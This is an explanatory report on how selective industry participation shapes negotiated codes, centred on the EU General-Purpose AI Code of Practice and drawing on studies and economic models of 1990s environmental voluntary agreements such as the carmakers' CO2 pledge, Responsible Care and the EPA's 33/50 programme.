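# How selective industry participation shapes negotiated codes for general-purpose AI risk

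## What a negotiated code is and why it matters who signs

A negotiated code is a set of commitments that a public authority works out with the firms it wants to restrain. Each firm then decides whether to sign. Governments turned to such codes for pollution in the 1990s, and later for food, consumer products and online platforms. Since July 2025 the European Union has had the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies a binding law, the EU AI Act. It covers AI models that can perform many different tasks and that other companies build into their own products.

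Drafters often cannot make a code both strict and acceptable to every firm. A firm has the most reason to reject a commitment that would change its conduct the most. If the drafters soften that commitment to keep the firm involved, they also soften it for everyone else. An authority can also try to make signing more attractive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, promised firms that follow the AI code a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than firms that show compliance in other ways, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Even so, Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only one of the three chapters.

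### Between a promise and a law

Environmental policy has an older vocabulary for these arrangements. FEEM's *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* sorts them by who sets the terms. Polluters may make commitments unilaterally, industry may negotiate an agreement with public authorities, or an environmental agency may design a scheme and invite firms to join. A negotiated code is the second kind. These terms are used loosely in practice, and the European Commission (2002) noted that people also used "agreement" for commitments by industry that were legally one-sided.

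Governments had practical reasons for trying voluntary agreements. In a survey of voluntary approaches in the EU, the OECD described environmental policy that still rested on emission standards and licences, and a wish to add closer cooperation with industry in setting and meeting targets. Voluntary agreements tend to be popular with those directly affected, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), and governments can use them where other instruments face strong political opposition. But this popularity is ambiguous evidence in their favour, because firms may like a code that lets them choose the cheapest way to reach a demanding target, or one that sets a target they were going to reach anyway.

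The consequences for a firm of refusing to join a code depend mostly on the law around it. Some codes have no statute behind them. A firm that stays out of such a code may lose some goodwill and some influence over the text, but it breaks no rule, and the authority has little to bargain with beyond praise and blame.

Other codes are negotiated while a legislature threatens to pass a statute. Firms then weigh the code against the law, tax or enforcement they expect if it fails, which is the code's background threat. If the code succeeds and the legislature doesn't pass the statute, every firm in the industry avoids it, including firms that never signed. Firms' willingness to make concessions also depends heavily on whether they believe the threat, and they have little reason to concede anything if parliament clearly lacks the votes.

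In the remaining setting, the statute is already in force and the code helps firms comply with it. A firm that refuses to sign still owes every duty in the law and has only turned down one way of proving that it complies. The EU's AI code works like this, which is unusual for a negotiated code. Older commentary on voluntary agreements often assumed that signatories would go beyond their legal obligations, and the IPCC included this in its definition, but the European Commission maintains that the AI code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act.

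The law can also change. When the code was published, IAPP noted that companies were attacking the EU's digital rules as too burdensome and that a revision might follow. The EU amended the Act a year later through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and one of the changes concerned codes of practice.

### The law behind the EU code

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers had added its separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

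Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, set out in the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
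- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests by rightsholders to keep their works out of data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the two sets of documentation unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can designate a model below that threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not carry systemic risk.

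For these models, *Article 55* adds four further duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

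These phrases are broad, and a firm could reasonably ask what counts as "adequate" protection. Articles 53 and 55 give providers the same ways to show compliance. Until a harmonised European standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Following a standard would give a firm a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming it complies, but following a code does not. A signature is therefore only useful evidence of compliance, and the European Union stated in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that codes have "limited legal effect".

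Article 56 governs how a code is drafted and assessed. The AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models and national authorities to help draft it, while civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the process. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and publish the result.

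Until July 2026, the Commission had a stronger power. Article 56 then allowed it to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect, which gave the code "general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus removed that power. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, but according to the amendment's preamble, providers should be able to rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

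As a fallback, the Commission could write common rules by implementing act if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. During the drafting, this gave firms some reason to want a finished text, but only a limited one, because the article uses "may" rather than "shall". The code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the Board judged it adequate. Common rules would now seem to require a new finding that the code is no longer adequate.

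Fines come under a separate provision, *Article 101*. According to the European Commission's text, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for any provider with a turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 100 billion euros could owe up to 3 billion. The Commission may impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to supply requested information or supplies misleading information, fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Declining to sign the code and breaking it are not among these grounds, but the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The article does not specify whether breaking a commitment could count against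 a signatory, as keeping one could count in its favour.

The code has three chapters, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches them to these duties. The Transparency and Copyright chapters serve Article 53. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories agree to document each model on a standard form and share the information with the AI Office and with companies that build on the model. Under the Copyright chapter, they agree to collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, respect machine-readable signals that reserve rights, and handle complaints from rightsholders. Under the Safety and Security chapter, which serves Article 55, providers of the most capable models agree to identify and test for systemic risks, decide before release whether those risks are acceptable, and report their reasoning to the AI Office.

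### Four choices and three outcomes

A firm can join a negotiated code, join part of it, stay out, or leave after joining. For firms that join the EU code, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they adhere to it. The Commission also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

A firm that signs only some chapters loses these advantages for the others. xAI, for instance, must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. However, a provider whose models carry no systemic risk can leave the Safety and Security chapter unsigned without losing anything, because it owes none of the duties that chapter covers.

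Companies that do not sign the code face more paperwork. The Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the ones in the code, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The gap analysis makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, because a company that objects to a measure may still have to explain what it does instead.

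A signatory may withdraw from the AI code at any time, as X withdrew from an earlier EU code on disinformation in 2023. Updates to the AI code also need new signatures, so participation can change with each revision.

These choices affect three outcomes. The first is stringency, which is how far a code's commitments go beyond what firms would have done without it. A code's length, severity of tone and distance from the law are poor guides to its stringency. The EU code may add no legal duties to the Act and still be stringent in practice, because it replaces general phrases with specific ones. For example, Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", while signatories accept deadlines as short as two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Bargaining over such details therefore shapes what the law means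 in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that wide discretion for providers, together with industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

Monitoring is the reporting and checking that show whether signatories keep their commitments. Under Article 56, the AI Office must aim to have participants report regularly on what they have done and what resulted, measured against performance indicators where appropriate. The number of signatories also affects monitoring, because signatories report against one common text, while the Commission has to judge each alternative route separately.

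A signatory defects when it leaves a code, drops some of its commitments, or stays in without keeping them. A withdrawal makes the news, but a signatory that neglects its commitments can go unnoticed for years if monitoring is weak. A code may then have a full list of signatories even though hardly any of them follow it.

### Free riders and selection effects

Firms can free ride on a negotiated code. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, define free riding as one firm benefiting from the actions of another without sharing the costs, and they note a persistent worry that voluntary programmes cannot avoid it. If the signatories' care keeps public trust in an industry high or prevents a harsher law, firms outside the code also benefit. So do firms that sign for appearances and then do nothing. A statute in force limits the problem because firms outside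 the code still owe the underlying duties, but only to the extent that the authorities enforce them.

Selection effects make it hard to measure whether a code works. Members of a running club are fitter than their neighbours, partly because many of them were fit before they joined. Similarly, firms that already test their models thoroughly can sign a safety code with little extra work. Comparing signatories with non-signatories will then make the code look effective even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Comparing each firm with its own past helps, though not if the firms that joined were already improving faster than the rest.

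A strict code can add less precaution than a lenient one if fewer firms sign it. Suppose that ten firms could each take up to ten units of precaution. Without a code, six careful firms take eight units each and four careless ones take none. A strict code demands ten units, and only the six careful firms sign. A lenient code demands four, and all ten sign. The strict code adds two units at each of the six careful firms, or 12 in all. The lenient code changes nothing at the careful firms but adds four units at each of the four careless ones, or 16 in all. The lenient code therefore adds more precaution, even though its signatories commit to only 40 units in total, compared with 60 under the strict code.

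With different numbers, the strict code would come out ahead. Adding up the firms' precautions also assumes that one firm's precaution is as good as another's. That is roughly right for a pollutant that mixes in the air, where a tonne avoided at one plant offsets a tonne emitted at another. It holds less well for risks that a single model could cause, because the conduct of the least careful provider may matter more than the total. If that provider doesn't sign, the careful firms cannot make up for its absence by doing more.

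## Pollution and energy agreements from the 1990s and what evaluators found

Carbon dioxide mixes in the air, so an authority that wants less of it can set a total for a whole industry and let the firms divide the work. European carmakers made an agreement of this kind in 1998. Almost every large manufacturer took part, and the agreement set a numerical target with a public deadline, but the industry missed the target by a wide margin.

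### The carmakers' agreement

In June 1996 the EU's national governments set a goal of cutting the average new car's emissions from 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995 to 120 by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) describes a strategy with three parts: an agreement with the industry, taxes that favoured efficient cars, and fuel-economy labels. The governments asked only that the agreement make "the major contribution" to the goal. The European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) committed itself to 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25% and about 70% of the way to the goal. The European Parliament objected to the idea of an agreement and wanted legal limits and a stricter objective.

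ACEA represented eleven companies, including Volkswagen, Renault, Fiat, BMW and the European arms of Ford and General Motors. The 140-gram target applied to the average across all the companies' new cars. No company had its own target, and each agreed only "to make every endeavour to contribute".

A manufacturer therefore risked little by free riding. If every manufacturer had started at 186 grams and one of them, with a tenth of the sales, had cut nothing, the others would have had to cut 51 grams each instead of 46 to bring the average down to 140. The idle company would then have escaped legislation along with the rest. The Commission's official reports would not have named it either, because ACEA's text stipulated that they would not refer to individual companies' results, to avoid distorting competition.

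The Commission relied on a threat to all firms rather than liability for individual ones. It had told the Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed, and it intended to do the same if ACEA broke its commitment. ACEA assumed that the commitment was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption. Such a threat applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither much reason to do more than its share. Economists began to model this problem formally in the same years.

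The text also left ACEA several ways out of its commitment. ACEA assumed that suitable low-sulphur fuels would be on sale and that nothing would hamper the spread of direct-injection engines. If the commitment harmed jobs or competitiveness, the two sides would review the situation and "make any necessary adjustments in good faith". ACEA also assumed that foreign competitors would accept equivalent duties, although it did not make its own commitment conditional on that. The Commission was already negotiating with the Japanese manufacturers and had invited the Korean ones. According to the Council of the European Union (2008), the Japanese and Korean associations both adopted commitments in 1999, with a deadline one year after ACEA's.

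The Commission attached special importance to an interim range for 2003 as a test of whether the agreement was working. ACEA estimated that its average would be between 165 and 170 grams by then. If the average was higher, the Commission would review the agreement thoroughly and consider a law. But ACEA wrote that the range "does not constitute a commitment of any sort", and the range was also generous. Reaching it meant cutting 16 to 21 grams in the first eight years, which left 25 to 30 grams for the last five, so the industry could reach it and still be well behind the pace it needed.

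Monitoring was to use two systems. One used data from the member states, so that the figures would not depend on the industry. The Commission and ACEA ran the other jointly to check whether the assumptions about fuels, competitors and technology remained valid. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the official results regularly came out late. Delay matters more than usual when an agreement's only sanction is a new law, because the law itself takes years to pass.

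In 2008 the average new car emitted 153.5 grams, according to the Commission's monitoring data in the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). The average had fallen by 32.5 grams since 1995, short of the 46 needed, or by 2.5 grams a year instead of about 3.5. The figure covers all manufacturers, and the EU had added twelve countries since 1995, so it only approximates ACEA's performance. Earlier monitoring reports had also corrected the averages by 0.7% for a change in the test procedure, but that correction, about one gram, is far too small to explain the 13.5-gram shortfall.

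Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) reports that it was clear by 2006 that the industry would fail to meet the agreement, and that this failure prompted the binding targets that followed. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2009 set a target for each manufacturer and charged those that exceeded it. In 2008, carmakers were already releasing special fuel-saving versions of their models, which Transport & Environment attributed to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new CO2-based car taxes. Some of the fall in emissions by 2008 may therefore be due to the law that replaced the agreement.

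The agreement may have had some effect. Average emissions fell by 17%, and DieselNet's *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a technical reference page, describes the agreements as an important factor in the shift to diesel cars. But because the Japanese and Korean manufacturers had also signed up, there was no large group of non-participants to use as a comparison for estimating what would have happened anyway.

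### Giving one firm something to lose

Germany's industry associations made a similar collective promise in 1995, pledging to cut CO2 emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005, and in return the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). A research institute checked progress every year, so the monitoring was more independent of the industry than in the carmakers' case. But the sanction was still collective, because a tax would have fallen on firms that had done their part as well as on those that had not.

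From 1996, by contrast, Denmark let an energy-intensive firm pay a lower rate of CO2 tax if it signed its own agreement with the Danish Energy Agency. The firm had to have its energy use audited and carry out the energy-saving measures that would pay for themselves within a few years. A firm that failed to do so could lose the lower rate.

This let the agency withdraw a benefit from one firm without punishing the others. It also removed most of the reward for free riding, because a firm that stayed out still paid the full tax however well the signatories behaved. The EU's AI code also rests on a law in force, so in that respect it is closer to the Danish scheme than to the carmakers' promise. But a Danish firm could calculate its tax saving exactly, while the AI code promises signatories lighter administration, whose value is hard to estimate.

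### Responsible Care and its outsiders

The effect of a code is easier to measure in American programmes, because many firms stayed outside them and the law required factories to publish their toxic emissions. The Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has kept since 1987, applies the same reporting rules to members and non-members.

The chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme. Members committed to over 100 management practices, but not to any particular level of emissions. Each firm set its own goals and assessed its own progress once a year,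 with no outside check. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions differed from that estimate.

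Firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known or more dependent on chemicals, or if their plants were dirtier than comparable ones. Selection therefore favoured dirtier firms, whereas the usual worry is that only the cleanest will sign. A dirty firm had more to gain from the programme's good name, and it could go unnoticed among respectable members as long as outsiders found it hard to tell them apart.

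The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but that drop alone doesn't show whether membership helped. Before 1990, members and non-members cut emissions at similar rates. In King and Lenox's firm-level estimates, the non-members' yearly rate of reduction then rose by about 11 percentage points, and the members' by only about 2. Members' emissions relative to comparable plants also improved more slowly than non-members', by roughly a ninth of a standard deviation a year.

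King and Lenox dealt with selection by controlling for each firm's size, visibility, branch and existing emissions. In another version of the analysis, which compared each firm with its own past, the members' lag behind comparable plants was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them, as membership rose from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier. The evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down.

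King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have had more effect on non-members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and neighbours to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would make a real benefit of the programme look like a failure. Similarly, when firms fear a law that would bind the whole industry, members and non-members may both reduce pollution, and the comparison will show no difference even though the threat worked.

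King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the code of American nuclear operators. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants. It twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had fewer firms, and regulation limited competition between them. King and Lenox concluded that a code probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge it.

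The chemical industry moved some way in this direction. In 2002 it answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system that had replaced the old codes, and to a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, as the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported. King later cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise", in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

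### Why studies of the 33/50 programme disagree

The EPA's 33/50 programme asked for results instead of management practices. It began in 1991 and aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency invited about 8,000 companies in several waves. Roughly 1,300 joined, accounting for over 60% of the 1988 emissions, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Companies did not have to accept a numerical target and could leave without penalty.

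The main reward for joining was good publicity. Innes and Sam (2008) note that the EPA called participation "enforcement neutral", meaning that it did not relax normal enforcement for companies that joined or increase scrutiny of those that refused. The European Commission, by contrast, warns companies that don't sign the AI code to expect more requests for information.

The country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. However, counting from 1988 credits the programme with reductions companies made in the three years before it existed. Evaluators who tried to separate the programme's effect from this earlier trend reached opposite conclusions. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating chemical companies cut their releases by more than others did. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*,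 replied in the same journal that the decline was a trend independent of the programme. Their 2011 study again found no effect, but Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found an effect.

| Study | Who counted as a participant | Comparison group | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon, 1999 | Chemical companies that joined | Chemical companies that did not | Participants cut more |
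| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Companies from 19 manufacturing groups | Invited companies that did not join | None beyond the existing trend |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | Individual plants that made a commitment | Other plants of the same participating companies | None |
| Bi and Khanna, 2012 | Individual plants that made a commitment | Plants in general, whether or not the parent company had joined | Participants cut faster |

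Part of the disagreement comes from how the evaluators recorded participation. The EPA recognised a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Treating all the company's plants as participants therefore mixes plants that made a commitment with plants that did not, which makes any real effect look smaller. In the *Reassessment*, participants reduced their releases significantly faster than non-participants, but the effect shrank when Bi and Khanna switched from plant-level to company-level data.

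The choice of comparison group matters even more. In 2011 Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. They tested whether plants that had also made their own commitments cut pollution more than their sister plants. This comparison removes differences between companies that sign and companies that refuse, but it would show no effect for a company that signed and then cleaned up all its plants equally. A comparison with plants of companies that never joined would detect that cleanup but would bring back the selection effect.

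These studies can therefore all be right about what they measured. Joining might have led companies to act company-wide, which would fit both of the plant-level results, or the companies that joined might have been cutting emissions faster anyway. There is some evidence that participants changed their practices as well as their emissions. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* estimates that they were 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt pollution prevention practices, after correcting for plants choosing whether to take part.

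Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found that, on average across programmes, participants' environmental performance was disappointing, as the trade magazine Environmental Protection reported in *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Darnall attributed this partly to weak goals. A participant could meet all of a programme's requirements and still do less than a non-participant that had set itself a harder target.

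### Early and late joiners

Averages of this kind treat all participants alike, but firms that join at different times often have different reasons. The EPA's WasteWise programme, which began in 1994, was open to any organisation that wanted to reduce its waste. Joining cost nothing, and partners could advertise their membership even if they didn't send in the annual report the EPA expected. Only about 150 partners sent one in 1999.

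Delmas and Keller sent a questionnaire to all 947 partners in December 1999 and received 106 replies. They used a probit model to estimate how each characteristic changed the probability that a partner reported. Partners that had joined to improve relations with the EPA or to learn about waste were more likely to report, as were those whose chief executive supported the programme. Partners that had joined because the programme was free were less likely to report.

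Partners that joined in 1999 were also less likely to report than those that joined in 1994. If a partner joining in 1994 had a 50% chance of reporting, the same partner joining in 1999 would have had an estimated chance of about 2%. Because there were so few replies, the margin of error runs from almost zero to 38%. None of the years in between differed significantly from 1994.

Delmas and Keller suggest that newcomers had learned that partners faced no penalty for failing to report. A simpler possibility is that partners that joined in 1999 may not yet have had a full year to report on when the questionnaire arrived in December. The sample also overrepresents reporting partners, who made up about three-fifths of those who replied, a far higher share than among partners as a whole. The study includes no non-participants and does not measure waste, so it can help explain who keeps a promise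 to report but cannot show whether the programme reduced waste.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho had better data for Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up to reduce greenhouse gases. The Clinton administration was considering tradable emission permits, and the industry wanted to show that it could do without them. Each utility chose its own commitment, reported on it every year, and could leave at any time "without penalty". The utilities that signed the programme's 124 agreements had generated about 60% of American utilities' electricity in 1990.

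The sample contained 132 large investor-owned utilities. Of these, 62 joined at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after taking part in more than a year of negotiations over the rules. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never did. Early joiners tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws. They spent more on dealing with regulators, more often belonged to the industry's trade association, and were more often among the largest sellers in their state. They had also invested more in pollution controls. Late joiners had invested less in these controls than the utilities that never joined.

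These differences make sense given what each group stood to gain. The Department of Energy had suggested that recorded reductions might earn credit under a future permit system, so a utility that was already cutting emissions had good reason to sign at once. Staying out later became awkward for the others. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996 the department was announcing commitments equal to almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged in 1992, so a latecomer could reasonably think that the programme would look successful even if it made no effort itself.

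To deal with selection, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then used these probabilities in place of the actual decisions to explain CO2 emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did no better than outsiders. When analyzed separately, early joiners had significantly lower emissions than outsiders, but late joiners did not. An earlier study of 50 utilities by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider had also found that participants as a whole did no better than outsiders in the first two years.

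The size of this effect is hard to believe. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants, but in their worked example a utility's emissions fall by 70%, from 0.69 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. The 14.1% appears to be that 70% divided by five years. The utilities in the sample generated more than three-quarters of their electricity from fossil fuels, and they could hardly have replaced most of that capacity so quickly.

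The likely explanation is that the model estimates emissions after 1995 without controlling for earlier emissions, so a utility that was already clean when it signed can count as evidence for the programme. The two-stage method is meant to remove such differences, but it works only if the factors that predict early joining affect emissions only through joining. That is doubtful here, because strict state politicians and regulators may push a utility to cut its emissions whether or not it joins. The finding that early and late joiners were different kinds of firm is much more secure than the finding that the programme made the early joiners cleaner.

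The "late" group also includes varied cases. Only 18 of the 124 agreements were signed after the ceremony, and utilities signed seven of those before the end of 1995. The clearest difference between the two groups is that the early joiners had helped to write the rules. A public authority can therefore learn more from who joined first than from the final number of signatures.

It is less clear how to handle members that join and then do little. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that serious members tolerate them because a visible departure could cause the whole agreement to collapse. Expelling them would make membership a more reliable sign of effort, but it might also deter firms that would have improved a little. As a compromise, Delmas and Keller propose several levels of membership, with the larger benefits reserved for the members that perform best.

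## Economic models of who signs and what they agree to, 1998 to 2011

The European Commission backed the carmakers' agreement with the threat of a law. Evaluators could measure how far emissions then fell, but not how much further they would have fallen under a stronger threat, or how many companies had to take part for the agreement to hold. From the late 1990s, economists studied both questions with small mathematical models in which firms weigh the cost of a commitment against the cost of the law they might avoid.

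### Bargaining with one firm

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who negotiates with one polluting firm, or with a representative of a whole industry, over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a requirement. Both sides take the probability that it will do so as given.

The firm compares the cost of an agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. Suppose that abating *a* units costs the firm *a*²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last, and that each unit is worth 4 to society. The best level for society is 4 units, where the last unit costs what it is worth. A law requiring 4 units would cost the firm 8. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay 4, so it will accept any agreement up to about 2.8 units. The regulator expects a net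 benefit of 4 from pursuing the law, and an agreement on about 1.2 units would yield the same net benefit. Both sides therefore prefer any agreement between 1.2 and 2.8 units to leaving the outcome to the legislature.

Bargaining power determines where in that range they end up. The agreement is set at 2.8 units if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and at 1.2 if the firm can. Trying for the law would produce 2 units on average, so the agreement may be better or worse for the environment than no agreement. The range rises with the probability that the law passes, and runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 units at 10% and from about 2.7 to 3.8 at 90%. A regulator with little bargaining power can therefore do about as well when the law is 90% likely to pass as one with strong bargaining power does when it is 50% likely.

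In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists. A higher probability of legislation generally raises the agreed level of abatement, and a high enough probability makes the socially best level possible but not certain. Even a 10% chance of legislation produces an agreement, so an authority shows very little by announcing one.

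Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, give two reasons why a regulator and firms can always reach a deal. First, both prefer a certain, moderate commitment to a gamble between a strict law and no law, because each further unit of abatement costs more and adds less net benefit. Second, an agreement saves the regulator the effort of getting a law passed.

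In practice, people work to change the probability of legislation. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, this probability depends on a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby, and an agreement that benefits society still emerges. Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator raise the probability by spending resources to make a better case to the legislature. They also let the firm cut some pollution on its own before talks begin.

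The early cut leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator works less on the case for legislation. The threat of a law weakens, and the firm gets an easier agreement. In this model, such self-regulation makes society worse off when an agreement follows it, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. The harm disappears if the regulator can influence how strict the law would be but not its chances of passing.

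### Why only some firms sign

De Vries (2011) pointed out in *On Coordination of Abatement* that a model in which one representative bargains for an industry leaves out how the members divide the work. Segerson and Miceli had already found that free riding among several firms could make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, asked whether free riding would prevent an agreement altogether.

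In this model, the regulator sets a cap on the industry's total emissions, much as the carmakers' agreement set an average for all new cars. If the industry meets the cap, the regulator does nothing more. If it doesn't, every firm pays an emissions tax high enough to enforce the cap. Each firm decides whether to sign, and the signatories divide the necessary cut equally. The other firms carry on as before.

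Dawson and Segerson looked for a group of signatories that would stay in the agreement without legal obligation, using a test that economists had developed for cartels and international environmental treaties. Signing must cost a member no more than the tax would, no member can gain by leaving, and no outsider can gain by joining. If S(*k*) is the cost to a signatory when *k* firms sign, and O(*k*) is the cost to an outsider, the two stability conditions, on leaving and joining, are S(*k*) ≤ O(*k* − 1) and O(*k*) ≤ S(*k* + 1).

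In a simple example, ten identical firms each emit 5.5 units, and a regulator wants to cut the total of 55 units by 20. Abating *a* units costs a firm *a*²/2. A tax of 2 per unit would achieve the cut, because each firm would abate until the marginal cost of abatement equaled the tax, which happens at 2 units. Each firm would spend 2 on abatement and pay 7 in tax on its remaining 3.5 units, for a total of 9.

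If *k* firms sign, each must abate 20/*k* units, at a cost of 200/*k*². With four signatories, the cost is 12.5 each, which is more than the tax of 9, so the deal fails. With five, the cost is 8 each and the deal holds, because if one firm left, the deal would collapse and that firm would pay the tax instead. A sixth signatory would bring the cost down to about 5.6, but any of the six could then leave and pay nothing, since the remaining five would still go ahead. So five firms sign, and the other five free ride because they have no reason to join.

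Dawson and Segerson prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. The only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members prefer the agreement to the tax. Free riding therefore makes the total cut more expensive, but doesn't reduce it or destroy the agreement. The industry pays 40 under the agreement instead of 90 under the tax, so it has good reason to lobby for the agreement. But 70 of that 90 would have been tax, which the government could spend. The abatement itself would have cost 20 if all ten firms had shared it equally, half of what the five signatories spend.

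In the model, a regulator would therefore always prefer the tax. Dawson and Segerson do not present this as advice, because they leave out possible advantages of agreements, such as better cooperation and less political resistance.

The model does not predict which five firms sign. Every firm would rather be an outsider, and a firm that could convince the others early on that it would never sign would save 8. The signatories need not be the firms with the lowest costs. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two unequal firms in which either could be the only signatory.

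All the firms may also stay out. A single firm with 5.5 units of emissions cannot cut 20, so if each firm expects the others to stay out, it is sensible for each to do the same. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome because none is better off with it. Laboratory experiments suggest that whether they do depends on the setting. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, found that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate were critical to the result. Trade associations and drafting meetings let firms communicate and find out who intends to stay out.

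The arrangement also depends on the fifth firm believing that its departure would bring the tax down on everyone. Dawson and Segerson assume that the regulator notices a failure and imposes the tax immediately, but European carmakers made their promise in 1998 and faced a binding regulation only in 2009. Firms also have to believe that the remaining members would give up. If four signatories have already bought their equipment, they may well keep using it, and the fifth can then leave more safely than in the model.

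### A weaker threat can bring more signatures

Dawson and Segerson treat the tax as certain if the agreement fails. Adding Segerson and Miceli's uncertain legislature to the ten-firm example unexpectedly raises the number of signatories. If the tax has only a 50% chance of passing, a firm expects to lose 4.5 instead of 9 when the agreement fails. Six signatories would each have to pay about 5.6, more than that expected loss, so seven must sign.

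| Chance of the tax | Expected cost of the tax to each firm | Firms that sign | Cost to each signatory | Industry's total spending on abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
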